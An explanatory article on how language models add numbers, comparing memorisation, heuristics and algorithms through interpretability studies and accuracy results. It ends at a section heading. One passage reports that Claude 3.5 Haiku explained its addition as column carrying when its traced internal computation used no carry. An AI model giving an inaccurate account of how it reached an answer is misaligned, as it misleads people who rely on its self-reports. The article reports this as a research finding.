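# Arithmetic heuristics in language models, and whether they work on unseen sums

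## What does it mean to learn sums from text without learning the method?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The GPT and Llama families learned to do this from huge collections of ordinary writing, and in the process became able to complete simple sums. Nobody programmed addition into them, yet given "36+59=" they will usually continue with "95". Researchers disagree about how they do it. The network might retrieve an answer it stored during training, carry out something like the method children learn at school, or combine many rough rules, none of which determines the answer alone. All three could give the same result for a sum that appeared in the training text, but they can give different results for sums that did not.

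### Predicting the next token

Training works one prediction at a time. The network receives "36+59=" and outputs probabilities for what comes next. The training procedure compares these with the actual continuation, "95", and adjusts the network's weights (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour) to make "95" slightly more probable after that string. This objective doesn't refer to quantities or columns, so any internal arrangement that makes "95" likely after "36+59=" satisfies it as well as any other. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small network starting from random weights can still learn three-digit addition this way, from equations alone.

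Language models read and write text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single digit or a whole number, and this choice changes the task of arithmetic. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the example 347+231=578. Llama 3 and Pythia have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, so the network receives four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and must produce 578 in one pass. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits, so the network receives eight tokens and produces the answer one digit per pass. The later passes can use the digits already written. Early Llama versions also used one token per digit (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026), but newer ones do not.

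To separate the effect of reading from the effect of writing, Baeumel and colleagues trained small networks on three-digit addition, units digit first, with every combination of reading and writing numbers whole or as single digits. By their account, the networks that wrote single digits learned fast and reliably however they read the input, and those that wrote whole numbers did not. The best saved versions fit this account less neatly. Accuracy was 100% with single digits throughout and 85.3% with whole numbers throughout, but about 99% for both mixed designs, including the one that wrote whole numbers. Still, the practical warning seems right that comparing two language models' arithmetic may partly mean comparing two different tasks.

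### Layers, neurons and logits

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in terms of a running state at each token's position. The state starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents the token. Each layer reads from the state and adds its output back, so at any depth the state is the sum of the initial vector and all the layer outputs so far. Attention layers move information between positions. Addition requires this because the model predicts the answer at "=", and the numbers are to its left. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the state into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely output.

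An MLP neuron is a single unit in an MLP layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat each neuron as a pattern detector *k* paired with a fixed vector *v*. If *x* is the running state, then, leaving out a constant term, the layer adds

output = Σ *m*ᵢ *v*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = max(0, *x* · *k*ᵢ)

A neuron adds its vector in proportion to how well the input matches its pattern, and adds nothing if the pattern is absent. The added vector can raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on general text rather than sums. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases, no single neuron in the layer ranked highest the token that the layer as a whole ranked highest. This makes it conceivable that rough rules could add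 up to an exact answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) based their "bag of heuristics" proposal on this account of how neurons combine.

### The school method

Column addition goes from right to left. For 36+59, the units column gives 6+9=15, which leaves 5 in the units place and carries 1 to the tens column. The tens column gives 3+5+1=9, so the answer is 95. Each step needs only the column's two digits and any carry from the previous column, and the same step works for every column, however long the numbers are.

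A carry from one column can cause further carries in the columns to its left. In 4567+5433, the units add up to 10, and the tens, hundreds and thousands each add up to 9. The carry from the units raises the tens to 10, which causes another carry, and this continues through every column to give 10000. If the last digit is lowered by one, the sum becomes 4567+5432 and the answer is 9999. A run of neighbouring columns that one carry passes through is called a carry chain, and in this one, changing the last digit changes every digit of the answer. This makes addition harder for a model that writes numbers in the usual order, starting with the highest digit. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that any algorithm that outputs the highest digit first must have access to all the digits of both numbers from the start.

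The length of a carry chain is only a rough guide to difficulty, because long chains are not all equally hard. If a column's own digits add up to 10 or more, it produces a carry regardless of what arrives from the right. The incoming carry only decides the matter when the digits add up to exactly 9. This may partly explain why *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that some constructed long-chain problems were easier than more varied problems with shorter chains.

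### Three accounts of a correct answer

A network that completes "36+59=" correctly may have stored the answer to each sum in its training data. It may instead use a set of heuristics, learned rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and favour certain answers, but don't determine the answer on their own. For example, a neuron might respond whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and raise the logits of all numbers ending in 5. Or the network may run an algorithm, a fixed procedure that is correct for every input of its kind, as column addition is.

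Memorizing a table of sums becomes a less plausible explanation as the numbers get larger. Numbers from 0 to 99 make 10,000 ordered pairs, which a large body of text could plausibly contain and a network could plausibly store. Numbers from 0 to 999 make a million. Lee and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 sums of up to three digits, about 1% of the possible pairs, and it answered slightly over 85% of new sums correctly. A table of the training sums could not produce those answers, but the result is consistent with both heuristics and algorithms, and distinguishing between them requires harder cases.

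| Account | New pair from the training range | Long carry chain | Longer number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Wrong, except by luck | No harder than other sums, if stored | Wrong |
| Heuristics | Mostly right, with near misses | Often wrong where a distant carry decides a digit | Mostly wrong, if the rules depend on size or position |
| Algorithm | Right | Right | Right |

Real networks may not fit these predictions neatly. A network that follows an algorithm but occasionally slips will also do worse on longer sums. If each column goes wrong 1% of the time, a twenty-column sum comes out right only about 82% of the time. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports errors in large 2025 models that largely fit independent slips at borderline carries. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so a procedure that passes a carry along inside a single pass may run out of them. Failure on long numbers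 is therefore weaker evidence against an algorithm than it first appears. Conversely, a rich enough set of heuristics could be right on every pair in its range, and some researchers would then argue that it could count as an algorithm.

### Three senses of "unseen"

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences in what tests withhold. The mildest test uses held-out pairs, in which both numbers lie in the training range but are never added together in the training data. Lee and colleagues built their ordinary test sets this way, by drawing random pairs and keeping them out of training. Even when 36 + 59 is held out, though, the training data may include other sums with 36 and others with 59. They therefore also ran a stricter test that removed 500 of the thousand numbers up to three digits from training altogether. A network that wrote its answers units digit first still scored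 100% on sums with the missing numbers, so it must have been relying on the digits rather than on having seen each whole number before.

Another sense concerns rare patterns inside the range. Lee and colleagues point out that uniform random sampling produces very uneven training data. Of the million pairs from 0 to 999, only 100 consist of two single-digit numbers, and sums with one or two carries are much more common than sums with none or three. Carries that pass through a long run of columns whose digits add to exactly 9 are rarer still. Among random pairs of numbers below a million, a carry starts in the units and passes through five such columns about 4.5 times in a million. A random test of a thousand sums will almost certainly contain no example. A network could therefore fail on every such chain and still get a perfect score, so a single accuracy figure on held-out pairs is weak evidence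 of how well it carries.

The most demanding test uses numbers longer than any in training, and success on it is called length generalisation. A network can do well on held-out pairs and still fail this test. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small network solved held-out single-digit problems such as 5+7 perfectly, then scored 0% on additions with inputs from 0 to 19. The paper interprets this as a sign that the network had not learned a general procedure. That is reasonable, although the network could also have failed because it had no practice reading two-digit inputs. Unfamiliar lengths can cause difficulty even when they are not longer than those in training. Lee and colleagues found that a network trained on every length but one struggled with the length left out.

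The kind of network tested matters just as much. Lee and colleagues worked mainly with a network of about 10.6 million weights that was trained only on equations. The experimenter chooses every training example for such a network, and so knows which sums are new to it. A language model such as Llama 3 8B, with roughly eight billion weights, learned arithmetic from general text, and it takes work to find out whether that text included "347+231=578". *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) investigates whether this larger kind of model works through digits and carries step by step or extracts patterns in some less orderly way. An equation-only network that learns to carry is evidence that a transformer can do so, but it doesn't establish whether Llama does.

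### Ablation, patching and probes

Test scores alone rarely show which account is right, so researchers also examine the network's internals. In ablation, they switch off part of the network, by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measure how performance changes. If switching off a neuron makes sums go wrong, the network was depending on it in some way. A neuron may still matter even if the sums stay correct, because other parts sometimes compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which backup parts restored about 70% of the lost effect.

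Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "36+52=" and saves the activity of one part of it. They then run the model on "36+59=", overwrite that part with the saved activity, and check whether the answer moves from 95 towards 88. Copying activity from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are separate questions, and that the results hold only for the kind of prompts tested.

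This distinction matters for heuristics because, in a system of many overlapping rules, a part can be sufficient without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs an idealised case in which patching any one part flips the decision, but removing any one part reduces the margin by only half and leaves the decision unchanged. Patching can also put a network into a state that no real input produces, where its behaviour may mislead researchers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Combining one coordinate from a point on the edge with the other coordinate from a second point can give a point outside the circle. They found such departures with several common methods, but say that many are harmless.

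A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the tens digit of the answer, from a model's internal activity. Baeumel and colleagues applied probes to their small networks at the "=" sign. When the network wrote one digit at a time, the probes could read only the units digit, which it wrote first. When it wrote whole numbers, they could read all three digits by the last layer. Belinkov (2021) emphasises in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also have memorised its training examples. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels reveals little about the model.

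## How can approximate rules give the exact answer to a sum never seen?

In the earlier example, 36+59, the last digits are 6 and 9, so the sum must end in 5, whatever the other digits are. If both numbers are below 100, that leaves nineteen candidates, from 15 to 195. Suppose a second rule uses the rough size of the two numbers to estimate that the total is between 88 and 97. Any ten consecutive integers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the two rules together give the exact answer, 95.

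The size estimate replaces an explicit carry, because it only has to be accurate enough to distinguish 95 from 85, the answer someone would get by forgetting the carry.

### Adding up the scores

A transformer adds up logits instead of crossing candidates off a list. The table uses invented numbers to show how this gives the same result. The size rule adds 10 to the logit of 92, 9 to the logits of 91 and 93, and so on down to zero. The last-digit rule adds 8 to the logit of every number ending in 5.

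| Candidate | Size rule | Last-digit rule | Total logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 91 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 92 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 94 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **95** | **7** | **8** | **15** |
| 96 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 105 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The size rule alone would give 92, and the last-digit rule alone would leave 85, 95 and 105 tied. The combined score peaks at 95, although neither rule alone gives 95 the single highest score. Language models make each probability proportional to *e* raised to the logit, so adding logits effectively multiplies probabilities. A candidate therefore needs reasonable support from both rules. With these numbers, 95 gets a probability of about 0.95 among all candidates from 0 to 198.

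An error in the size rule can make the answer wrong by exactly ten, with the last digit still right. If the rule were centred on 89 instead of 92, 85 would score 14 and 95 would score 12, so the output would be 85 instead of 95.

### Why the rules cover new pairs

The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Each number has ten possible last digits, so 100 rules cover every case, and each applies to 100 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The rule for 6 and 9 applies to 16+29, 46+79 and 36+59. If 36+59 never appears in training, a network could still learn the rule from the other 99 pairs.

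Rough size can work in the same way. The numbers from 0 to 99 can be divided into twenty groups of five neighbours, so that 36 falls in 35–39 and 59 falls in 55–59. Any sum of a number from the first group and a number from the second lies between 90 and 98, a range of nine integers. One rule for each pair of groups makes 400 rules, and the 100 last-digit rules bring the total to 500, against 10,000 stored answers. Groups of ten would be too coarse, because the tens digits alone don't determine whether there is a carry. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, and that range includes both 85 and 95, which have the same last digit.

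A network could also add two approximate magnitudes directly, without using groups. Training isn't guaranteed to produce such rules, but a network that has learned them can answer a new pair of numbers without further learning.

### How precise the estimate must be

Let *T* be the true total and *E* the estimate. The other numbers with the same last digit as *T* lie at least 10 away from it, so choosing the one nearest to *E* gives the right answer whenever

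|*E* − *T*| < 5

This tolerance of 5 units is the same however long the numbers are, so the allowed relative error for a total *T* is 5/*T*. That is 5% for a total near 100, 0.5% near 1,000 and 0.0005% near a million, becoming ten times stricter with each extra digit. An estimate accurate to within 3% is therefore good enough for most two-digit sums but nearly useless for six-digit ones.

A network could loosen this requirement by learning rules for longer endings. Rules for the last two digits would widen the tolerance to 50 units, but the network would need 10,000 of them. In general, rules for the last *k* digits allow an error of up to 5 × 10ᵏ⁻¹, and there are 10²ᵏ of them. The network could also work in stages, first estimating roughly where the total falls within its hundred, then using the last digit to make that exact, and then using a rough estimate of the whole total to choose the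 right hundred. Each stage tolerates an error of 5% of its range, but every additional digit needs another stage, and nothing in training on short numbers would lead a network to form the later ones.

There is some sign that real models compensate for imprecise codes. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents a number by its remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The remainder on division by 100 alone would identify any number up to 99, so the others look redundant. Goodfire calls the reason for them an open question, but suggests that the code for 100 is too coarse to separate 17 reliably from 16 and 18, and that a code for odd and even helps the model tell them apart.

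### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The argument so far shows that rough rules could work. The most detailed evidence that a large language model uses them comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=". A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method and describes this sum more fully.

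Single neurons in a large model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers from a set of 30 million units, which they call features. Only about 235 features are active at a typical token, and many respond to something a person can recognise. Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model". For a given prompt, the researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They drew an attribution graph with features as nodes and contributions as edges, removed the weak parts, and grouped similar features by hand.

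They also ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts from "calc: 0+0=" to "calc: 99+99=", and it answered every one correctly. They plotted each feature's activity at the "=" sign on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature that responds to particular last digits appears as a regular lattice, and one that responds to the total appears as a diagonal stripe.

In the graph for 36+59, the computation splits into two paths. In one, features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature that responds when a number near 36 is added to one near 60, which feeds a feature for totals near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that combination of endings, which feeds one for totals ending in 5. The later layers combine the two results.

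This is close to the two-rule example, but messier. Ameisen and colleagues also found a pathway of intermediate precision, and a feature just before the output for totals ending in 95. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last few layers. The rules also feed into one another, from features of the inputs to features of the total. Ameisen and colleagues therefore call this a "graph of heuristics", which they present as an extension of the "bag" that Nikankin and colleagues had proposed. I see no conflict between the findings, though a system with ordered stages is closer to a procedure than a loose collection of rules is.

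### Why the network needs a look-up step

The researchers call the features in the middle of each pathway look-up features, because they work like entries in a memorised addition table. Their presence follows from how a single unit operates. At the "=" sign, a unit receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second, and becomes active if the two together exceed a threshold. Write *s*(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) for this combined input. Then

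*s*(6, 9) + *s*(7, 8) = *s*(6, 8) + *s*(7, 9)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a unit is active for both 6+9 and 7+8, as a detector of totals ending in 5 would have to be. Both terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. The unit would then also respond to 6+8=14 or 7+9=16, neither of which ends in 5.

A single unit therefore cannot detect in one step, from the separate numbers, that their sum ends in 5. It can detect one combination of endings, such as 6 and 9, by activating only when both are present, and a later layer can pool several such detectors. Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern in the connections between features. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the look-up features for 6+9, 7+8 and so on.

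### What happened when the researchers suppressed each pathway

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's accuracy in Haiku itself. They set groups of features to the negative of their normal activity, a stronger intervention than ablation, and recorded the effect on later features and on the answer.

Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 shut down the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, the sum of 39 and 59, as if a 9 had replaced the 6. The same logic predicts 92 when the feature for a number ending in 9 is suppressed, but the answer was 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The answer 98 wouldn't rule out carrying anyway, since column addition of 39 and 59 gives the same result. The separation between the pathways is better evidence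 against carrying. Features for totals near 92 stayed active without the last-digit pathway, and suppressing the rough-size inputs didn't affect the last-digit pathway. This independence is hard to explain by column addition, where the tens digit depends on the result of the units column.

Suppressing the look-up feature for 6 and 9 spread the output over a range of about five numbers. That fits the precision argument, because the last-digit rule can pick out the exact answer from a range of up to ten numbers. However, this evidence comes from one sum and a forceful intervention. A smaller 18-layer model, which is a looser comparison, had similar but less precise features and got 98.6% of the two-digit sums right. The researchers suggest that the imprecision may explain the errors.

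### How closely the replacement model matches the original

The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, for which they give a normalised error of 21.7% in reproducing the MLP outputs, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

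When they study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly, but the two models may still reach it differently. In tests on the 18-layer model, a disturbance had similar effects in both one layer later, but the effects grew less alike over further layers. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can show that information about 36 reached the "=" sign, but not why the attention layers moved it there.

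The way the researchers compute the graph nearly guarantees that an intervention suppressing one feature will have the predicted immediate effect on the next, so the informative results are the later effects, especially changes in the final answer. The published examples are also selected successes, since Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

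Addition is probably among the safer cases, because the grid of 10,000 sums shows everything a feature does on that range. When the researchers judged only from examples of ordinary text, they at first thought a look-up feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for totals ending in 5.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found a similar division in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the model's own neurons rather than a trained substitute set of features. They ran the same range of sums through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured how much individual MLP neurons contributed to each answer. For each of the ten possible last digits, they found a neuron whose contribution separated sums with that ending from the rest with a score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, where 0.5 is chance and 0 or 1 is perfect. As a check, they looked for neurons that track remainders after dividing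 by numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 or 7, and the scores stayed near chance. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest these may instead track the approximate total.

### The same rule in text that isn't a sum

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's look-up feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside written arithmetic, which would be unlikely if the model had stored "36+59=95" as a string. In one table of astronomical measurements, earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, and the model predicted that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a column of costs that rose by about $9,000 a row, from $26,880 to $35,820.

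A model can also use addition to predict the publication year in an academic citation. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960 and volume 36 in 1995. To predict 1995 from the volume number, a model can add 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, although the citation contains no plus sign and doesn't mention 1959. The look-up feature for 6 and 9 was active here, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, so a rough rule and a last-digit rule were again active together. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the last-digit rule requires.

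A model can also use the result of a look-up in a later step instead of outputting it. Haiku correctly evaluates "(4 + 5) * 3" as 27. Its features for 4+5 pushed towards the answer 9, but also fed into features that used the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, helped to favour multiplying the 9 over outputting it.

Goodfire reports similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model appears to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February, using the same part of layer 18 that handles written sums. The steering experiments behind this claim amplified the number codes to many times their natural strength, so they show that the mechanism can control the answer but give less clear evidence of how much it normally does.

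These examples are evidence against a table indexed by the exact wording of each sum, because a rule that works across minutes, dollars and volume numbers has to depend on the numbers themselves. They don't prove that any particular sum was new to the model, since Haiku's training text may have included both 36+59 and the *Polymer* citation.

### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the answer to 36+59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the one-word answer in that conversation and found the same look-up, last-digit and size features as before. The graph has a counterpart to adding 6 and 9, but none to carrying the 1.

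The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain from text written by people, who describe column addition. It learned to add by being trained to predict answers, which produces whatever internal method predicts them well, whether or not that method matches the explanation. The graphs are incomplete, so some carrying could in principle happen in the part that the error nodes cover. But the features the researchers found account for the answer without carrying, so the model's explanation is poor evidence that it carried anything.

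This mismatch applies when a model answers immediately, in a single word. If it first writes out the units column and the carry, those steps may contribute to the result.

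## Do language models answer sums that were not in their training text?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's training text probably included 36+59, although nobody outside Anthropic can check. We know that language models can answer unseen sums of longer numbers because there are too many such sums for the training text to include them all. People disagree more about what a correct answer to a new sum implies about the model's method, and they were arguing about this before any language model could add reliably.

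### Two early arguments

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, expected language models to fail at even the smallest sums. They argued that a system trained only to predict text has access only to form (the marks on the page) and can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between those marks and something outside language. They illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps the undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns the statistics of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But it can't help when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, because it has never connected the word "sticks" to any objects.

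Bender and Koller treated arithmetic as another example of something outside the text. They gave GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights, the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five random continuations. Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five) and one turned into dialogue. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

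That prediction had failed by May 2020, two months before the conference where the paper appeared. OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger model also trained to predict text, scored 100% on two-digit addition. This result doesn't refute the paper's wider argument about meaning, because arithmetic was a poor test of it. The octopus needed to know what sticks are, but the right continuation of "3+5=" depends only on the symbols, so a model could complete every sum correctly without connecting "eight" to eight objects.

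The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang takes an intermediate position in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He compares a language model to a lossy compression program, which saves space by discarding detail. The smallest compressed version of a file of a million worked calculations would probably be a calculator program, which would also get calculations right that were never in the file. GPT-3, by contrast, was right nearly all the time with two-digit numbers but only about 10% of the time with five-digit ones. Chiang accepts that it wasn't reciting, since few web pages contain "245 + 821", but concludes that it had learned only "a superficial approximation of the real thing".

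This is close to what researchers later called a bag of heuristics. But Chiang couldn't see the model's internals, so he based his argument on how its accuracy falls with length.

### GPT-3's accuracy by length

His figures match those in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The researchers tested the model on 2,000 random problems of each type. The model did best in the few-shot setup, where the prompt contained some solved examples before the question and the model's weights stayed fixed.

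| Digits | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

A 13-billion-weight version of the 175-billion-weight model solved only about half of the two-digit problems. These results are also out of date. The 2025 paper *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2b-it, which has roughly two billion weights, scored 98.3% on three-digit addition with no solved examples in the prompt.

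Occasional mistakes in carrying out a correct procedure would also lower accuracy on longer numbers, but GPT-3's accuracy falls too steeply for this to be the only explanation. If errors in each column are independent, 80.2% accuracy on three-digit sums implies about 93% accuracy per column. At that rate, GPT-3 should have answered about 75% of four-digit sums and 69% of five-digit sums correctly.

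Some of GPT-3's failures may also have come from how the numbers were split into tokens, rather than from the addition itself. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, points out that a fixed vocabulary of tokens splits large numbers in unpredictable ways. If one number splits after its second digit and the other after its third, the model has to match up the digits by column before it can add them.

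The survey adds that GPT-3 could handle some large numbers that may appear often in text, such as 12345678+87654321. This sum is also unusually easy, because every column adds up to 9 and nothing carries. Sums that are common in text are often easy too, so it is hard to tell how much their frequency helps the model.

### Searching the training text

To check for memorisation, the OpenAI researchers searched GPT-3's training text for their three-digit test problems in two forms, like "245 + 821 =" and "245 plus 821". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 did better on the subtractions, but if it were repeating stored strings, one would expect it to do better on the additions, since more of them were in the text.

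They also noticed that wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, and took this as a sign that the model was trying to do the computation. Chiang cites the same mistake as evidence that it had not learned arithmetic. The two readings are compatible. If the model were recalling whole sums from a table, there would be no reason for its answers to be wrong by exactly one carry, so these errors do count against memorisation. But they don't imply that the model has a carrying procedure that occasionally fails, because a slightly low size estimate can also turn 95 into 85, as in the earlier example.

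An exact-match search can miss many passages that contain the answer to 245+821. The text might include "821 + 245", "245+821" without spaces, "1066 − 821 = 245", the two numbers written one above the other, or an invoice listing 245, 821 and a total of 1,066. None of these matches either search pattern. The experiments on Haiku suggest that such passages matter, since the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in tables and citations that contained no plus sign. A near copy such as 245+822=1067 may also help the model if it can adjust a remembered answer by one.

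Finding a sum in the training text is also weak evidence that the model memorised the answer. The sum may have appeared once in hundreds of gigabytes of text and had no lasting effect on the model, or it may have appeared many times and the model still computes the answer by rule. If 36+59 was in Haiku's training text, the size and last-digit pathways show that Haiku used rules anyway.

### What counting can establish

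GPT-3 answered about 1,604 of the 2,000 three-digit additions correctly, and the search found 17 of the 2,000 in the training text. If GPT-3 had memorized all its correct answers, the search must have missed about 99 of every 100 sums that were there. Including sums written in the reversed order might double the number of matches, and other spacings and layouts would add more, but the number would have to rise more than ninetyfold. That is unlikely but possible, because there are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a very large body of training text could contain most of them.

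It is much harder to believe that the model was remembering answers for five-digit numbers. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of them, ten thousand times as many as for three-digit numbers. If the training text contained as many five-digit sums as three-digit ones, the share of pairs that a similar search would find would fall from just under 1% to about one in a million. GPT-3 got at least 9% of five-digit sums right. Chiang used the model's five-digit accuracy to show that it hadn't learned arithmetic, but that accuracy is also some of the best evidence that it wasn't remembering answers.

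Results from newer models are very strong evidence that they can answer sums they have not seen. *AI-rithmetic* gave several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hundred random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. Accuracy fell with length for all of them, but the published error counts imply that the six models without a code tool got at least 27,000 of their 60,000 sums right. Only 6,000 of the 60,000 sums used numbers of ten digits or fewer, so at least 21,000 of the correct answers were for longer numbers. There are about 8 × 10²¹ possible pairs of eleven-digit numbers, and more at greater lengths, so almost none of those answers can have been memorized. Some of the models may have worked through intermediate steps before answering, so the result is weaker evidence of what they can do in a single pass, but the sums were still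 new to them.

This evidence rules out only a memorised table of whole sums. A model would also pass the test if it had memorised the hundred sums of two single digits and applied them column by column, or if it had a good enough set of heuristics.

### Checks on open training data

Some developers now publish their training data, so outsiders can repeat OpenAI's search. The closest recent attempt is in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, which tests versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The paper looks for 98 different test equations of each length in the model's post-training data, the examples and graded problems that developers use after the model has learned from general text. It finds 76 of the two-digit equations, one of the four-digit equations and none of the six-digit equations.

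More than three quarters of the two-digit sums were in the post-training data alone, and the pretraining text is far larger. A random two-digit sum is therefore hardly ever one the model hasn't seen. The results for longer numbers are more encouraging, but according to the paper, the model could still have seen those equations during pretraining. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have searched the whole pretraining text of an open model for its test sums.

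Another approach is to estimate which documents influenced a given answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. For each question, the researchers ranked documents by their estimated influence on the model's output and inspected the top 500. For factual questions, the top 500 contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical reasoning questions, they almost never contained the answer, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one of these mathematical questions also tended to influence the answers to others that required the same kind of calculation.

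This is evidence that the models drew more on worked examples of a procedure than on stored results. But the evidence comes from problems the models solved in writing, and influence scores are estimates. Nobody retrained these models without the documents to see whether the answers changed.

### Why do models do better with common numbers?

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, because its training corpus, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then gave the model 5,000 additions, each with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50. With two solved examples in the prompt, the model got 88.2% right.

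Razeghi and colleagues then ranked the first numbers by frequency. Accuracy was 16.8 percentage points higher for the most common tenth than for the least common tenth. When the same numbers were multiplied, the gap was 77.6 points and overall accuracy was 35.9%. The researchers argue that a model that had learned arithmetic should do about equally well with 23 and 24, however often each appears in text.

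If the model memorises sums, how often it has seen a particular sum should matter most, and some of the results fit this explanation. When the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number and the correct answer occurred within a few words of each other, the gap for addition rose to 21.9 points, and to 31.0 with sixteen solved examples in the prompt.

But heuristics would also make accuracy rise with a number's frequency, even on pairs the model had never seen. A rule for numbers near 36 gets better with every passage in which such a number matters, and the model's internal representation of 36 becomes more precise. The solved examples are also weak evidence for heuristics. GPT-J got only 1.6% of the additions right with no examples in the prompt, so two examples were enough to bring out an ability that the question alone didn't.

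Common numbers may also make sums easier, just as 12345678+87654321 is easier because it has no carries. They tend to be small or round, and adding 20 to a number never produces a carry from the units. A model that carried properly but sometimes made mistakes would therefore also do better on them. The frequency comparison doesn't correct for size or carries, and Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder. The size of the gap also matters, because if the model was perfect on the most common tenth of numbers, it was still right about 83% of the time on the least common tenth.

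Their finding shows that GPT-J's arithmetic was uneven in a way that column addition isn't. It can't show how the model handles unseen sums, because even the "rare" numbers in this test appear in the Pile millions of times, and most of the 5,000 sums probably appear there too. Testing unseen sums requires controlling the network's training data.

### Training on a known part of the table

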